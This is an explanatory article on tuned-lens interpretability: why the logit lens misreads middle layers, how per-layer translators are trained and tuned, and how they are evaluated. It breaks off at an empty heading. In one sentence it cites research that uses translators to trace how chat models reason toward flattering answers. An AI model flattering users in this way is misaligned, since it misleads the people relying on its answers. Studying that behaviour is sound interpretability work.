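# Training and evaluating tuned-lens translators for each transformer layer

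## Why can a middle layer not be read with the model's own output matrix?

A tuned lens is a tool for reading the inner layers of a language model. The model predicts the next piece of text through a long series of layers, and only the last layer yields a prediction that people can inspect directly. The tuned lens adds a small learned map, called a translator, to each layer, which turns that layer's unfinished state into a prediction too. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and used it to follow predictions from layer to layer and to detect malicious inputs.

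Translators fix an older method, the logit lens, which needs no training because it applies the model's own output matrix directly to the middle layers. This works surprisingly well on some models but produces nonsense on others, and the cause of the nonsense determines what a translator has to learn.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, numbered from 0 to 50,256. In the largest GPT-2, a table called the input embedding converts each number into a vector with 1,600 coordinates, and 48 layers then alter this vector one after another. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state.

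A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state at depth l, and F is the next layer's computation. Each layer has its own F, which consists of attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward network works on each position separately. In a toy model with two coordinates instead of 1,600, adding an update of (3, 0) to a hidden state of (−1, 1) gives (2, 1). The running sum of all the updates is the residual stream.

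The unembedding follows the last layer. It rescales the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation), then multiplies it by an output matrix that holds one vector per token. This gives every token a score, or logit. Suppose the toy model has only three tokens: "cat" with the vector (1, 0), "dog" with (0, 1) and "the" with (0, 0). If we ignore the normalisation, the hidden state (2, 1) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

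Researchers commonly score such predictions with cross-entropy, perplexity or KL divergence. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A token given a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Perplexity is the exponential of that average. If two tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, they score 1 and 3 bits, which average to 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. It can be computed without knowing the actual next token. If the model gives two tokens 1/2 each and a lens gives them 1/4 and 3/4, the divergence is ½·log₂(2) + ½·log₂(2/3), or about 0.21 bits.

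### The logit lens and why it works on GPT-2

Since layers only ever add, one can write the model's output starting from any middle layer:

output = softmax(U[h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L))])

where U is the unembedding and L marks the last layer. The logit lens sets every update after h(l) to zero and keeps the rest:

logit lens = softmax(U[h(l)])

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and found that the results made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones that converged on the final answer. After "GPT-3, an" the middle layers proposed "enormous" and "massive". In most cases the model's eventual top choice already ranked high by the middle of the network, though not always: when a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma"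 surfaced only in the very last layers.

Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the output matrix can read the middle layers at all. nostalgebraist imagines a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to its input. No information is lost, but the output matrix could not decode the middle layers. Two features of training discourage such rotations. In a residual network, a layer that does nothing is very easy to learn, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favours many small changes over one large one. A single change of size 4 adds a penalty of 16, while four changes of size 1 add a total of 4.

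### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, an open-source replication of GPT-3 and the next model family nostalgebraist tried. A modified lens that kept the model's last layer and zeroed only the updates in between helped somewhat, but even with it, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B (2.7 billion parameters) before layer 21. They also found the logit lens unreliable on the multilingual BLOOM and Meta's OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of these models, its top prediction was often the input token itself, such as "cat" after "cat", which is rarely a plausible continuation.

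This echo has a fairly simple mechanism. Many models use the same matrix for input embedding and output, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B do this and the Pythia models do not, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). In a tied model, applying the output matrix before any layer has run is close to looking a token up in the table that produced it. How long the echo lasts varies. Judged by their top predictions, GPT-2's hidden states almost never resemble the input after the first layer. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more persistent effect. Residual connections carry the current token forward while training rewards predicting the next one, and in the pretrained models studied, the hidden states switched from resembling the input to resembling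 the output only deep in the network.

The problem seen in models from 2021 and 2022 persists in newer ones. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with learned maps on 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. From the first layer, the learned maps ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20% of positions, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the final phase of the network, which covered the last fifth of the layers on average across the eight models in the paper.

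### Marginal bias

A middle layer's prediction could be bad because the model has not finished its computation or because the lens misreads the layer. Comparing average predictions can separate these two causes. For each token in the vocabulary, we average the probability that the lens at layer l gives it over every position in a large dataset, which produces a distribution q. Averaging the model's final output probabilities in the same way produces p. The KL divergence of q from p is the lens's marginal bias, which measures its systematic over- or under-prediction of certain tokens.

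A lack of information about the context does not by itself cause marginal bias. A predictor that ignored the context and always output the average frequency with which the model predicts each token would have a marginal bias of exactly zero.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues measured a marginal bias of about 4 to 5 bits for the logit lens at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the lens. Between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B, they found a bias of only 0.0068 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives a typical token a sixteenth of its proper average probability (a geometric average, weighted by the model's own predictions), while 0.0068 bits is a shortfall of about half a percent. A small model can therefore be much worse than a large one at predicting text and still get the average probabilities nearly right, which the logit lens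 on GPT-Neo fails to do.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the successive readings of a biased lens should not be treated as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in. Such readings move predictably toward the tokens the lens had underrated, whereas a rational forecaster's beliefs do not move in a direction that an observer can predict. Anyone who knew the direction could bet against the forecaster and win on average.

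### A missing offset or a different basis

Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes for the logit lens's errors. First, the later layers may add updates whose average is far from zero. The unembedding then relies on a constant that those layers supply, and the logit lens omits it because it sets their updates to zero. Second, the layers may use different bases, meaning different coordinate systems for encoding features as directions. As evidence for the second cause, they cite a few outlier dimensions with very large variance and a gradual drift in the statistics of the hidden states.

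A constant offset in the vectors can be mistaken for a different basis. In the comments under a forum post, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, Arora at first attributed the readout's failure on GPT-Neo to a "totally wacky basis" that lasts until the final layer. One clue was that the model's input embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.225 in the small GPT-2. Further comments in the thread reported a large constant in every embedding. The vectors had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. Subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity to 0.0024. A constant that large also distorts the readout, because the output matrix then favours whichever token has the longest vector, whatever the input. The offset explains the similar embeddings, but nobody in the thread measured it in the middle layers, so its effect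 there remains unsettled.

The toy model shows why we cannot settle the question from the symptoms. One input ends in the hidden state (2, 1), which the model decodes as "cat", and another ends in (1, 2), which it decodes as "dog".

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | (2, 1): "cat" | (1, 2): "dog" |
| Middle layer, if later layers add (3, 0) to everything | (−1, 1): "dog" | (−2, 2): "dog" |
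| Middle layer, if it stores the final state turned by 90° | (−1, 2): "dog" | (−2, 1): "dog" |

With either the offset or the rotation, the logit lens decodes both inputs as "dog" and shows a marginal bias toward "dog". Adding (3, 0) to the middle layer corrects the offset completely. No constant corrects the rotation, because making input A decode as "cat" requires raising the first coordinate by more than 3 relative to the second, and then input B decodes as "cat" too. A matrix that rotates the vectors back corrects both inputs.

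A translator can correct for both a change of basis and a missing offset, because it multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A and adds a learned bias vector b before the unembedding. The learned values of A and b are therefore evidence about the cause. If all layers share a basis and only an offset is missing, b should make nearly all of the correction. It should be close to the average of everything the later layers add, while A should stay close to the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. A translator moved to another layer would then need a new b but little change to A.

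If the basis drifts across layers, the bias b alone should leave most of the error, and the matrix A should differ from the identity, more so in layers further from the output. Neighbouring layers would have similar bases, so a translator should still work one or two layers away and get steadily worse with distance. Drift is a milder condition than the one in nostalgebraist's imaginary network, where each layer has an arbitrary rotation and a translator would be useless even in the adjacent layer. Real models could have both an offset and a drifting basis.

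The echo on BLOOM and OPT-125M is evidence against a pure offset, since the echo changes with the input token and a constant does not. Much recent work starts from the basis account. Lopardo and colleagues write that the logit lens assumes a common basis, which is "often not the case". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give much the same reason for using another lens. Lombardo and colleagues leave the bias vector out of their analysis because it only shifts every state by the same amount, but a shift of this kind may be what the logit lens is missing.

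A third possibility, which complicates the reading of A, is that the answer may not yet be in the middle layers in any coordinates, because later layers write it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models of the GPT-2 type and found that attention's updates lay at 75 to 96 degrees to the final output at every layer. An update at 90 degrees contributes nothing when the unembedding is applied. On average, the final prediction did not become and remain the top-ranked token until layer 9.2. If the last layers only rotated existing content toward the output, a rotation should account for the change in the hidden state. The best-fitting rotation captured 38% of the change, and the hidden state grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can do. Oskin also found rotation from one layer to the next in the frame that holds the models' concepts, so drift and late writing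 can coexist.

If what later layers add to the hidden state also matters in larger models, a learned matrix could outperform a constant without translating anything, by predicting from the middle layer's hidden state what those layers usually add. This prediction is limited because a translator uses the hidden state at only one position, so it lacks the information that later attention layers have yet to bring in from other positions.

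## How is a translator for each layer trained?

With the matrix A and bias vector b of a layer's translator, the lens turns that layer's hidden state h into the prediction

TunedLens(h) = Unembed(Ah + b)

where Unembed is the model's own unembedding followed by the softmax. If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, this is the logit lens. In a model whose hidden states have d coordinates, A has d × d entries and b has d.

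The formula suits models that normalise the input to each layer's computation but not the residual stream itself. This is by far the more common design. Belrose and colleagues excluded OPT-350M from their results because it normalises the stream.

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

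loss = KL(final output ‖ lens output) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability of token v in the model's final output, q(v) is its probability in the lens's prediction, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Because p(v) weights each term, the loss is largest when the lens gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability in the final output.

### One training step

In each training step, the frozen model processes a batch of text once. The training program saves the hidden state after every layer and the final probabilities at every position. Each translator then transforms the hidden states of its own layer, and the unembedding turns the results into predictions. The program compares each layer's predictions separately with the final probabilities.

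The derivative of this loss with respect to the lens's score for a token is q(v) − p(v), so an update raises the scores of tokens to which the lens gives too little probability and lowers the scores of those to which it gives too much. The gradient passes back through the unembedding but updates only A and b, so the output matrix and the model's layers don't change. Because no translator's loss depends on another translator's output, one pass through the model supplies training data for all of them.

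For GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues kept the model's last layer in the lens. The translated state passes through that layer before the unembedding. During training, the gradient passes back through the layer, but its weights stay fixed too.

Most of the arithmetic is in the unembedding. In the largest GPT-2, multiplying a hidden state by A takes 2.56 million multiplications, and multiplying the result by the output matrix takes 80 million. Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. Belrose and colleagues used a batch of 262,144 tokens, which produces 13 billion scores per layer and fills 53 gigabytes at four bytes per score. The usual remedy is gradient accumulation, in which the program processes the batch in small pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the translators only at the end.

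*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reduced training time and memory use by scoring only the model's 256 most probable tokens at each position and rescaling both distributions to sum to one over those tokens. On the smallest GPT-2, peak memory fell from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and training ran 1.59 times as fast, but the KL divergence at the final layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. This method changes the objective because the lens can put any amount of probability on the remaining tokens without a penalty. It also worked poorly in early layers. A second version also scores a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted so that the gradient is correct on average.

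### Why the target is the model's own output

A translator could instead be trained to predict the token that actually comes next in the text, as the model itself was. Suppose a document contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but the model expects "Sydney" after "is", even though a middle layer's hidden state contains a clue to "Canberra" that the later layers never use. A translator trained on the text would learn to use that clue. Its prediction would be more accurate than the model's, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model was about to predict.

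The KL loss is lowest when a translator gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" the same probabilities as the model does, even if the model gives the wrong one a higher probability. Belrose and colleagues chose this loss because earlier work had shown that probes trained on true labels can learn things the model has not. Training one predictor on another's output probabilities is a form of distillation. These probabilities also give the translator more information than the text would, because they cover every token in the vocabulary, while the text supplies only one correct token per position.

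Because the loss compares only outputs, it does not constrain how a translator arrives at its prediction. A translator may match the model's prediction of "Sydney" by using features that the later layers ignore.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a model with two coordinates and three tokens, and leave out the normalisation. A state (x, y) gives the tokens scores of x, y and −x − y. For one input the final state is (2, 0), so the scores are 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The middle state for the same input is (0, 2). The logit lens reads it as 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016, which swaps the first two tokens. The third token adds nothing to the KL divergence because both distributions agree on it, and the other two give

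0.867 · ln(0.867 / 0.117) + 0.117 · ln(0.117 / 0.867) ≈ 1.50 nats

A rotation by 90 degrees removes the error. The matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns (x, y) into (y, −x), so it maps the middle state (0, 2) to (2, 0). With b = 0, the KL divergence falls to zero.

Training has to find such a matrix in small steps. If A starts as the identity, the differences q − p for the three tokens are −0.75, 0.75 and 0. The gradient for b is the sum of each difference times its token's output vector, which is (−0.75, 0.75). Each column of the gradient for A is this vector multiplied by one coordinate of the middle state. The first column is zero because the state's first coordinate is zero, and the second column is (−1.50, 1.50).

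The six gradient values form a vector of length 2.37. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1, to that limit. A step of size 1 against the clipped gradient moves the translated state from (0, 2) to (1.58, 0.42) and cuts the KL divergence from 1.50 to 0.05 nats. Without clipping, the same step size would overshoot to (3.75, −1.75) and leave a divergence of 0.30 nats.

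After this step A is not a rotation, and training on this one input need not make it one, because b = (2, −2) would correct the input equally well with A left at the identity. As with the "cat" and "dog" inputs earlier, distinguishing a rotation from an offset requires a second input. A real translator has millions of entries to determine, so training it requires a large and varied sample of text.

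### The 2023 recipe

Belrose and colleagues initialized every translator to the identity, so training began from the logit lens. They concatenated documents and split the text into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Each update used 128 chunks, or 262,144 (2^18) tokens, and training lasted 250 updates, for a total of about 66 million tokens.

The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each step, which speeds up progress where successive gradients agree. Nesterov's version also corrects for where the momentum is about to carry the weights. The learning rate started at 1.0, or 0.25 if the lens kept the model's last layer, and fell linearly over the 250 steps. Clipping limited the gradient to a length of at most 1, which keeps the steps small relative to the matrix. With 1,600 coordinates, the identity matrix has a length of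 40 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so a clipped step at the full learning rate changes it by at most a fortieth of its length, before momentum is included.

Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Small models need much less hardware. Levmckinney (2023), in *pythia-160m-deduped*, logged a run of 3 hours and 39 minutes on a single A10 GPU for the 160-million-parameter Pythia.

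That run used the default optimiser settings of the method's software library. The library's tutorial, Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses*, also uses the defaults without listing them, and the library's home page, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, warns that the interface may change without a change in the major version number. Anyone repeating the recipe should therefore set the values explicitly or record the code version, as Levmckinney's log does.

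*What do your logits know?* (2026) adopts all of this recipe's hyperparameters. Lombardo and colleagues used the same library but trained on 226 million tokens, enough for 864 updates at the 2023 batch size. Their training and validation losses agreed closely at every layer, so the translators had not overfitted to their training text.

The recipe also includes a weight decay of 0.001, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. What this does to a translator depends on how the program stores it. One can write the same map in a residual form:

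Ah + b = h + Wh + b, where A = I + W

and I is the identity matrix. Both forms can express exactly the same translators. If the program stores A, weight decay pulls A toward the zero matrix, which would erase the hidden state. If it stores W, weight decay pulls W toward zero and A toward the identity, so that without any evidence from the data the translator stays at the logit lens. The pull is modest but not negligible. If the learning rate falls from 1.0 to zero over 250 steps, a decay of 0.001 would by itself shrink the stored matrix by about 12%, leaving momentum aside.

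The library's code uses the residual form, so if a learned A is close to the identity, that is partly because of the penalty. Pettyjohn and colleagues also use this form. *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) uses it too, but restricts W to a product of two narrow matrices, which removes most of the parameters.

### Matching the final hidden state instead

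Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues published a similar method, in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), at the same time as the tuned lens. They fit a matrix A to predict the final hidden state itself, minimising the average squared distance between Ah and the final state. *Estimating Prediction Confidence with Tuned Lens*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Inseq, notes that this map is linear, whereas a translator is affine. The map has no bias vector, so it cannot directly supply a missing constant.

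Least squares has a practical advantage, because the best matrix follows from a formula:

A = (Σ h_final hᵀ)(Σ h hᵀ)⁻¹

Both sums run over the training positions. The method has no learning rate and never computes scores for the whole vocabulary. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the second sum before inverting it, which keeps the entries of A small.

The disadvantage appears when the middle state does not determine the final state, for instance because later attention layers have yet to bring in information from other positions. Suppose that in the two-dimensional model, the same middle state leads to a final state of (4, 0) half of the time and (−4, 0) the other half. The model then gives almost all of the probability to either the first token or the third, and in both cases gives the second token 0.018.

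The least-squares prediction is the average of the two final states, (0, 0), which gives each token a probability of one third. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.491, 0.018 and 0.491, the distribution with the lowest average KL divergence. The translated state (1.10, −2.20) produces this distribution, to rounding. Its average KL divergence from the final output is 0.68 nats, compared with 1.01 for the least-squares prediction. Neither final state resembles (1.10, −2.20), so a translator trained with the KL loss can predict the output well without reconstructing the hidden state. The two methods should differ less near the output, where fewer outcomes are still possible.

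### A new output matrix for every layer

Another option is to replace the model's unembedding with a new one trained for each layer. Tseng and De Sa (2026) did this in *L3* to study models with large lookup tables between the layers. For each layer, they trained a new normalisation and output matrix, both initialised from the model's own.

Training a new output matrix for each layer requires far more parameters than training a translator, because an output matrix has one row per vocabulary token. In the largest GPT-2, each output matrix has 50,257 × 1,600, or 80 million, parameters, while a translator has 2.6 million. In Tseng and De Sa's largest model, which has 2,048 coordinates and a vocabulary of 180,000 tokens, the ratio is almost 90 to 1. New output matrices for all 28 layers have about 10.3 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as the 2.6-billion-parameter model itself, while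 a full set of translators would have about 117 million.

| | Translator, 2023 recipe | New output layer, L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per layer (d = 2,048, 180,000 tokens) | 4.2 million | 369 million |
| Optimiser | SGD with Nesterov momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 1.0 | 0.0003 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Tokens per update | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| Updates | 250 | 256,000 |
| Distinct training tokens | 66 million | 4.2 million |

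The L3 recipe goes through its small training set 500 times, so it processes 32 times as many tokens as the 2023 recipe, though it uses about a sixteenth as much text. Belrose and colleagues also tried new unembeddings, but these needed considerably more training steps and larger batches than translators did, and often ended with a worse perplexity.

The worse results are more likely due to the difficulty of fitting so many parameters, many of which belong to rare tokens, than to a lack of flexibility. If we ignore the normalisation and write U for the output matrix, a translator's scores are U(Ah + b) = (UA)h + Ub. Apart from the constant Ub, a translator is therefore equivalent to a new output matrix of the form UA, and a free output matrix could take that form or many others. The restriction also helps with interpretation, because every layer's prediction passes through the same output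 matrix U, so differences between layers cannot come from using different output matrices.

Tseng and De Sa also reverse the KL divergence, putting the lens's distribution first, which changes the best prediction. In the example with two possible final states, the reversed loss is lowest when the lens averages the scores of the two outcomes instead of their probabilities. The lens then gives each token one third, as least squares does. KL values from the two kinds of lens are therefore not directly comparable.

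### Which text to train on

A translator matches the model on average over its training text, so its predictions can depend on the choice of text. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained translators on part of the validation set from the model's own pretraining and evaluated them on a separate part. This text resembles the model's training data, but the model has not seen it before. Familiar passages can produce unusual hidden states. For example, after "It was the best of times", the translated predictions of Pythia 12B became very confident in early layers, which Belrose and colleagues took as a sign of memorisation. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation sets, so for these models the researchers used the validation set of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code.

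Few developers now publish their pretraining data, so lenses are often trained on substitute text. The 11 lenses in chutommy's *Tuned Lenses* can be used to compare how different corpora affect lenses for the same model. They cover versions of OLMo 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model has one lens trained on the Pile's validation set and one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Three of the models have another lens trained on text chosen to match the model: OLMo 3's own pretraining mix, the general-purpose SlimPajama corpus for Mistral, and a blend of web text, code and mathematics for Gemma 2. For OLMo 3, this means the model's real pretraining mix can be compared with two outside sources.

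The corpus can matter a lot when the texts differ in language. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge-regression maps for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 English texts and again on 100 Chinese texts. They applied both maps to the same hidden states from 80 prompts and compared the top tokens. They also broke each top token's score down into features, which are directions shared by the output vectors of related tokens, and checked whether the same feature contributed most under both maps.

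| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese maps | Layer 21 | Layer 24 | Layer 26 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different top token | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Same dominant feature | 11% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

Some of the disagreement between the two maps is only a difference in language. At layer 26, the top tokens differ on 78% of prompts, but the dominant feature is the same on 60%, so on many prompts the maps must have different but related top tokens, such as a word and its translation. At layer 21, this accounts for very little of the disagreement, since the dominant feature matches on only 11% of prompts.

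Random variation between small samples could also produce disagreement. He and colleagues tested for this with the Jacobian lens, which uses a layer's average first-order effect on the final state instead of a map trained to match the output. On another model, Ministral-3-8B, two Jacobian lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on 1 to 10% of prompts, while lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts disagreed on 64 to 100%. Sampling noise explains little of the difference for that lens. The ridge maps had no such control, and 100 texts is very little data for fitting a full matrix, so noise may account for more of their disagreement.

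A likely explanation is that each map learns what the later layers usually do on its training text. On English text, those layers turn the idea of London into the English word, and a map fitted only on such text has no examples of any other outcome. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English Jacobian lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese one ranked the Chinese name first, although both were applied to the same hidden state. He and colleagues conclude that the language of a lens's top tokens does not establish which language the model is working in.

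These experiments did not include translators trained with the KL loss on tens of millions of tokens, but such translators also average over their training text, so the same problem could arise wherever that text differs from the material under study. Such mismatches are common. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained translators on RedPajama, an open replication of a general pretraining corpus, and used them to follow how chat models reason toward flattering answers. *What do your logits know?* uses translators trained on the Pile, a text corpus, to study models that answer questions about images.

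A training corpus can also be too narrow. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) trains translators only on questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and applies them to other prompts from the same task. Replacing the logit lens with these translators had no significant effect on the paper's results. The check used one random seed and a few layers and did not compare corpora, so it does not show how such translators would behave on other text.

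The most direct safeguard is to train a second lens on different text and check whether a finding still holds. Many users will instead download a trained lens, for example from EleutherAI's *tuned-lens* collection. The library's maintainers ask contributors to state the dataset and exact training command for each lens, so users can check whether the training text resembles their own.

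## How close do the translated predictions come to the model's output at each depth?

Researchers evaluate trained translators by applying them to held-out text and scoring the prediction at every layer, which usually gives a curve with one point per layer. Papers on the tuned lens use four main measures: perplexity, KL divergence, top-1 agreement and marginal bias. A lens can do well on one measure and badly on another.

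### What each measure can hide

Perplexity measures how well a lens predicts the actual text. It is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so each extra bit of loss doubles it. A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 2³ = 8, and a loss of 4 bits gives 16. Equal increases in perplexity can therefore reflect very different increases in loss. Going from 8 to 16 adds 1 bit, while going from 64 to 72 adds only 0.17 bits.

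It is tempting to subtract the model's own loss from the lens's loss and treat the excess as the distance between their predictions. That distance is what the KL divergence measures, and the two quantities can differ even in sign. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 3/4 and "Canberra" 1/4, while a lens on a middle layer gives the reverse. The KL divergence is

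¾ · log₂(3) + ¼ · log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.79 bits

If the text continues with "Canberra", the lens has a loss of 0.42 bits and the model has a loss of 2 bits, so the excess loss is −1.58 bits. The lens predicts the text much better than the model does, but it approximates the model's output poorly.

The two formulas differ only in their weights:

KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

excess loss = Σ r(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

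Here p(v) and q(v) are again the model's and the lens's probabilities for token v, and r(v) is how often v follows such a context. If "Sydney" followed three times out of four, both quantities would be 0.79 bits. On ordinary text, a good language model's probabilities are fairly close to the real frequencies, so the two measures tend to give similar curves.

The translated predictions can differ from the model's output when something misleads the model. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to that of random guessing by the final layer. Scoring the lenses only on correct answers would therefore rank the early layer above the final one, even though the final layer gives the model's output.

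Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. It is easy to understand but ignores confidence. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the lens gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the top tokens agree, but the KL divergence is 1.7 bits. If the model gives them 0.51 and 0.49 and the lens gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top tokens disagree, but the divergence is only about a thousandth of a bit. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of protein models, reports both measures because probability can shift a lot without changing the top token.

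Marginal bias compares only average predictions, so a lens can have a low marginal bias and still be inaccurate. Because KL divergence is convex, marginal bias cannot exceed the average KL divergence of the individual predictions, so a high value means that the lens is inaccurate. The logit lens's marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B therefore implies an average KL divergence of at least 4 to 5 bits at the same layers.

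### The token-frequency floor

An early layer may contain very little information about the next token. A lens can still do far better there than a uniform guess by assigning each token a probability equal to its average frequency, whatever the input, because a few common tokens make up much of any text. Any useful lens has to beat the score of this constant prediction.

For a lens that ignores the context, the average KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

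average KL = KL of the constant prediction + marginal bias

A lens that ignores context and has a marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits is 4 to 5 bits worse than the constant prediction. If the model's average probabilities match the token frequencies in the text, the lens's perplexity is 16 to 32 times that of the constant prediction.

A biased lens can do worse than the floor even when it carries information about the context. For example, suppose a model has only two tokens and two equally common contexts, and the first token has a probability of 75% in context A and 25% in context B.

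| Prediction | First token in A | First token in B | Average KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Constant at the average frequency | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Biased lens | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1.10 |
| Biased lens plus a constant offset | 75% | 25% | 0 |

The biased lens distinguishes contexts A and B as strongly as the model does. Its odds for the first token are 1 to 7 in A and 1 to 63 in B, while the model's are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, so both differ between contexts by a factor of nine. Multiplying both of the lens's odds by 21, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the first token's score, reproduces the model's output exactly. Without this correction, the lens scores nearly six times worse than a fixed prediction that is the same in every context.

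A large improvement over the logit lens at an early layer can therefore have two explanations. The translator may have made hidden information readable, as in the table, or it may have learned little more than the token frequencies. If A is zero, the translated state is b for every input, so the lens always gives the same prediction. That prediction can only approximate the average frequencies, because b has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, but it can come close enough to remove most of a large bias.

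Belrose and colleagues don't report how well a constant prediction would do, so their curves show how far the tuned lens is ahead of the logit lens but not how far it is ahead of that baseline. A stricter baseline would predict from the current token alone. Every hidden state starts as that token's embedding, and "San" is enough to make "Francisco" likely without any processing by the layers. Lombardo and colleagues' learned maps recovered the model's top token from the first layer at about 20% of positions, and pairs like this may account for a good part of that figure.

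### The first measurements

Belrose and colleagues evaluated each model on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens from held-out text, so sampling error has almost no effect on the curves. If the loss varies by about 3 bits from token to token, the standard error of the average is below a thousandth of a bit. The true error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it is still tiny compared with the differences between lenses.

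For the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its predictions also tended to converge smoothly on the final output, with the perplexity falling from one layer to the next.

The models compared here share an architecture, a training set and a codebase, but came from separate training runs. Perplexity at a given depth varied less between them under the tuned lens than under the logit lens. A likely reason is that each run produces different coordinates and offsets in the middle layers, which affect the logit lens but which a translator can undo. If so, much of the variation between the logit-lens curves would not reflect how far each model's computation has progressed.

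The tuned lens also had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. The logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, so translators help even on a model where the older method doesn't fail. The GPT-Neo curves are not directly comparable with the others because both lenses keep the model's last layer for that family, so every point includes one layer of the model's own nonlinear computation.

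Adding a translator still helps when the lens keeps the last layer, so the two do not correct only the same fault. Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, each with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases.

Translators also removed most of the marginal bias. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network, while the tuned lens had a much lower bias. One can see why from the gradient for b described earlier. At the minimum of the loss, its average is zero:

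Σ (average q(v) − average p(v)) · u(v) = 0

where u(v) is the output vector of token v. (This leaves out the normalisation, the weight decay and any last layer kept in the lens.) The remaining errors in the average probabilities have to cancel out in every coordinate. If a lens gives too little probability to a whole group of tokens with similar output vectors, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and training corrects them. The condition does not force the bias to zero, because in the largest GPT-2 it supplies 1,600 equations for 50,257 tokens.

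The betting argument against the logit lens applies less to a lens with almost no marginal bias, because betting on the tokens it underrates on average would bring no easy profit. The lens could still err predictably in particular contexts, such as computer code or quotations, because marginal bias is an average over all contexts.

### Larger and newer models

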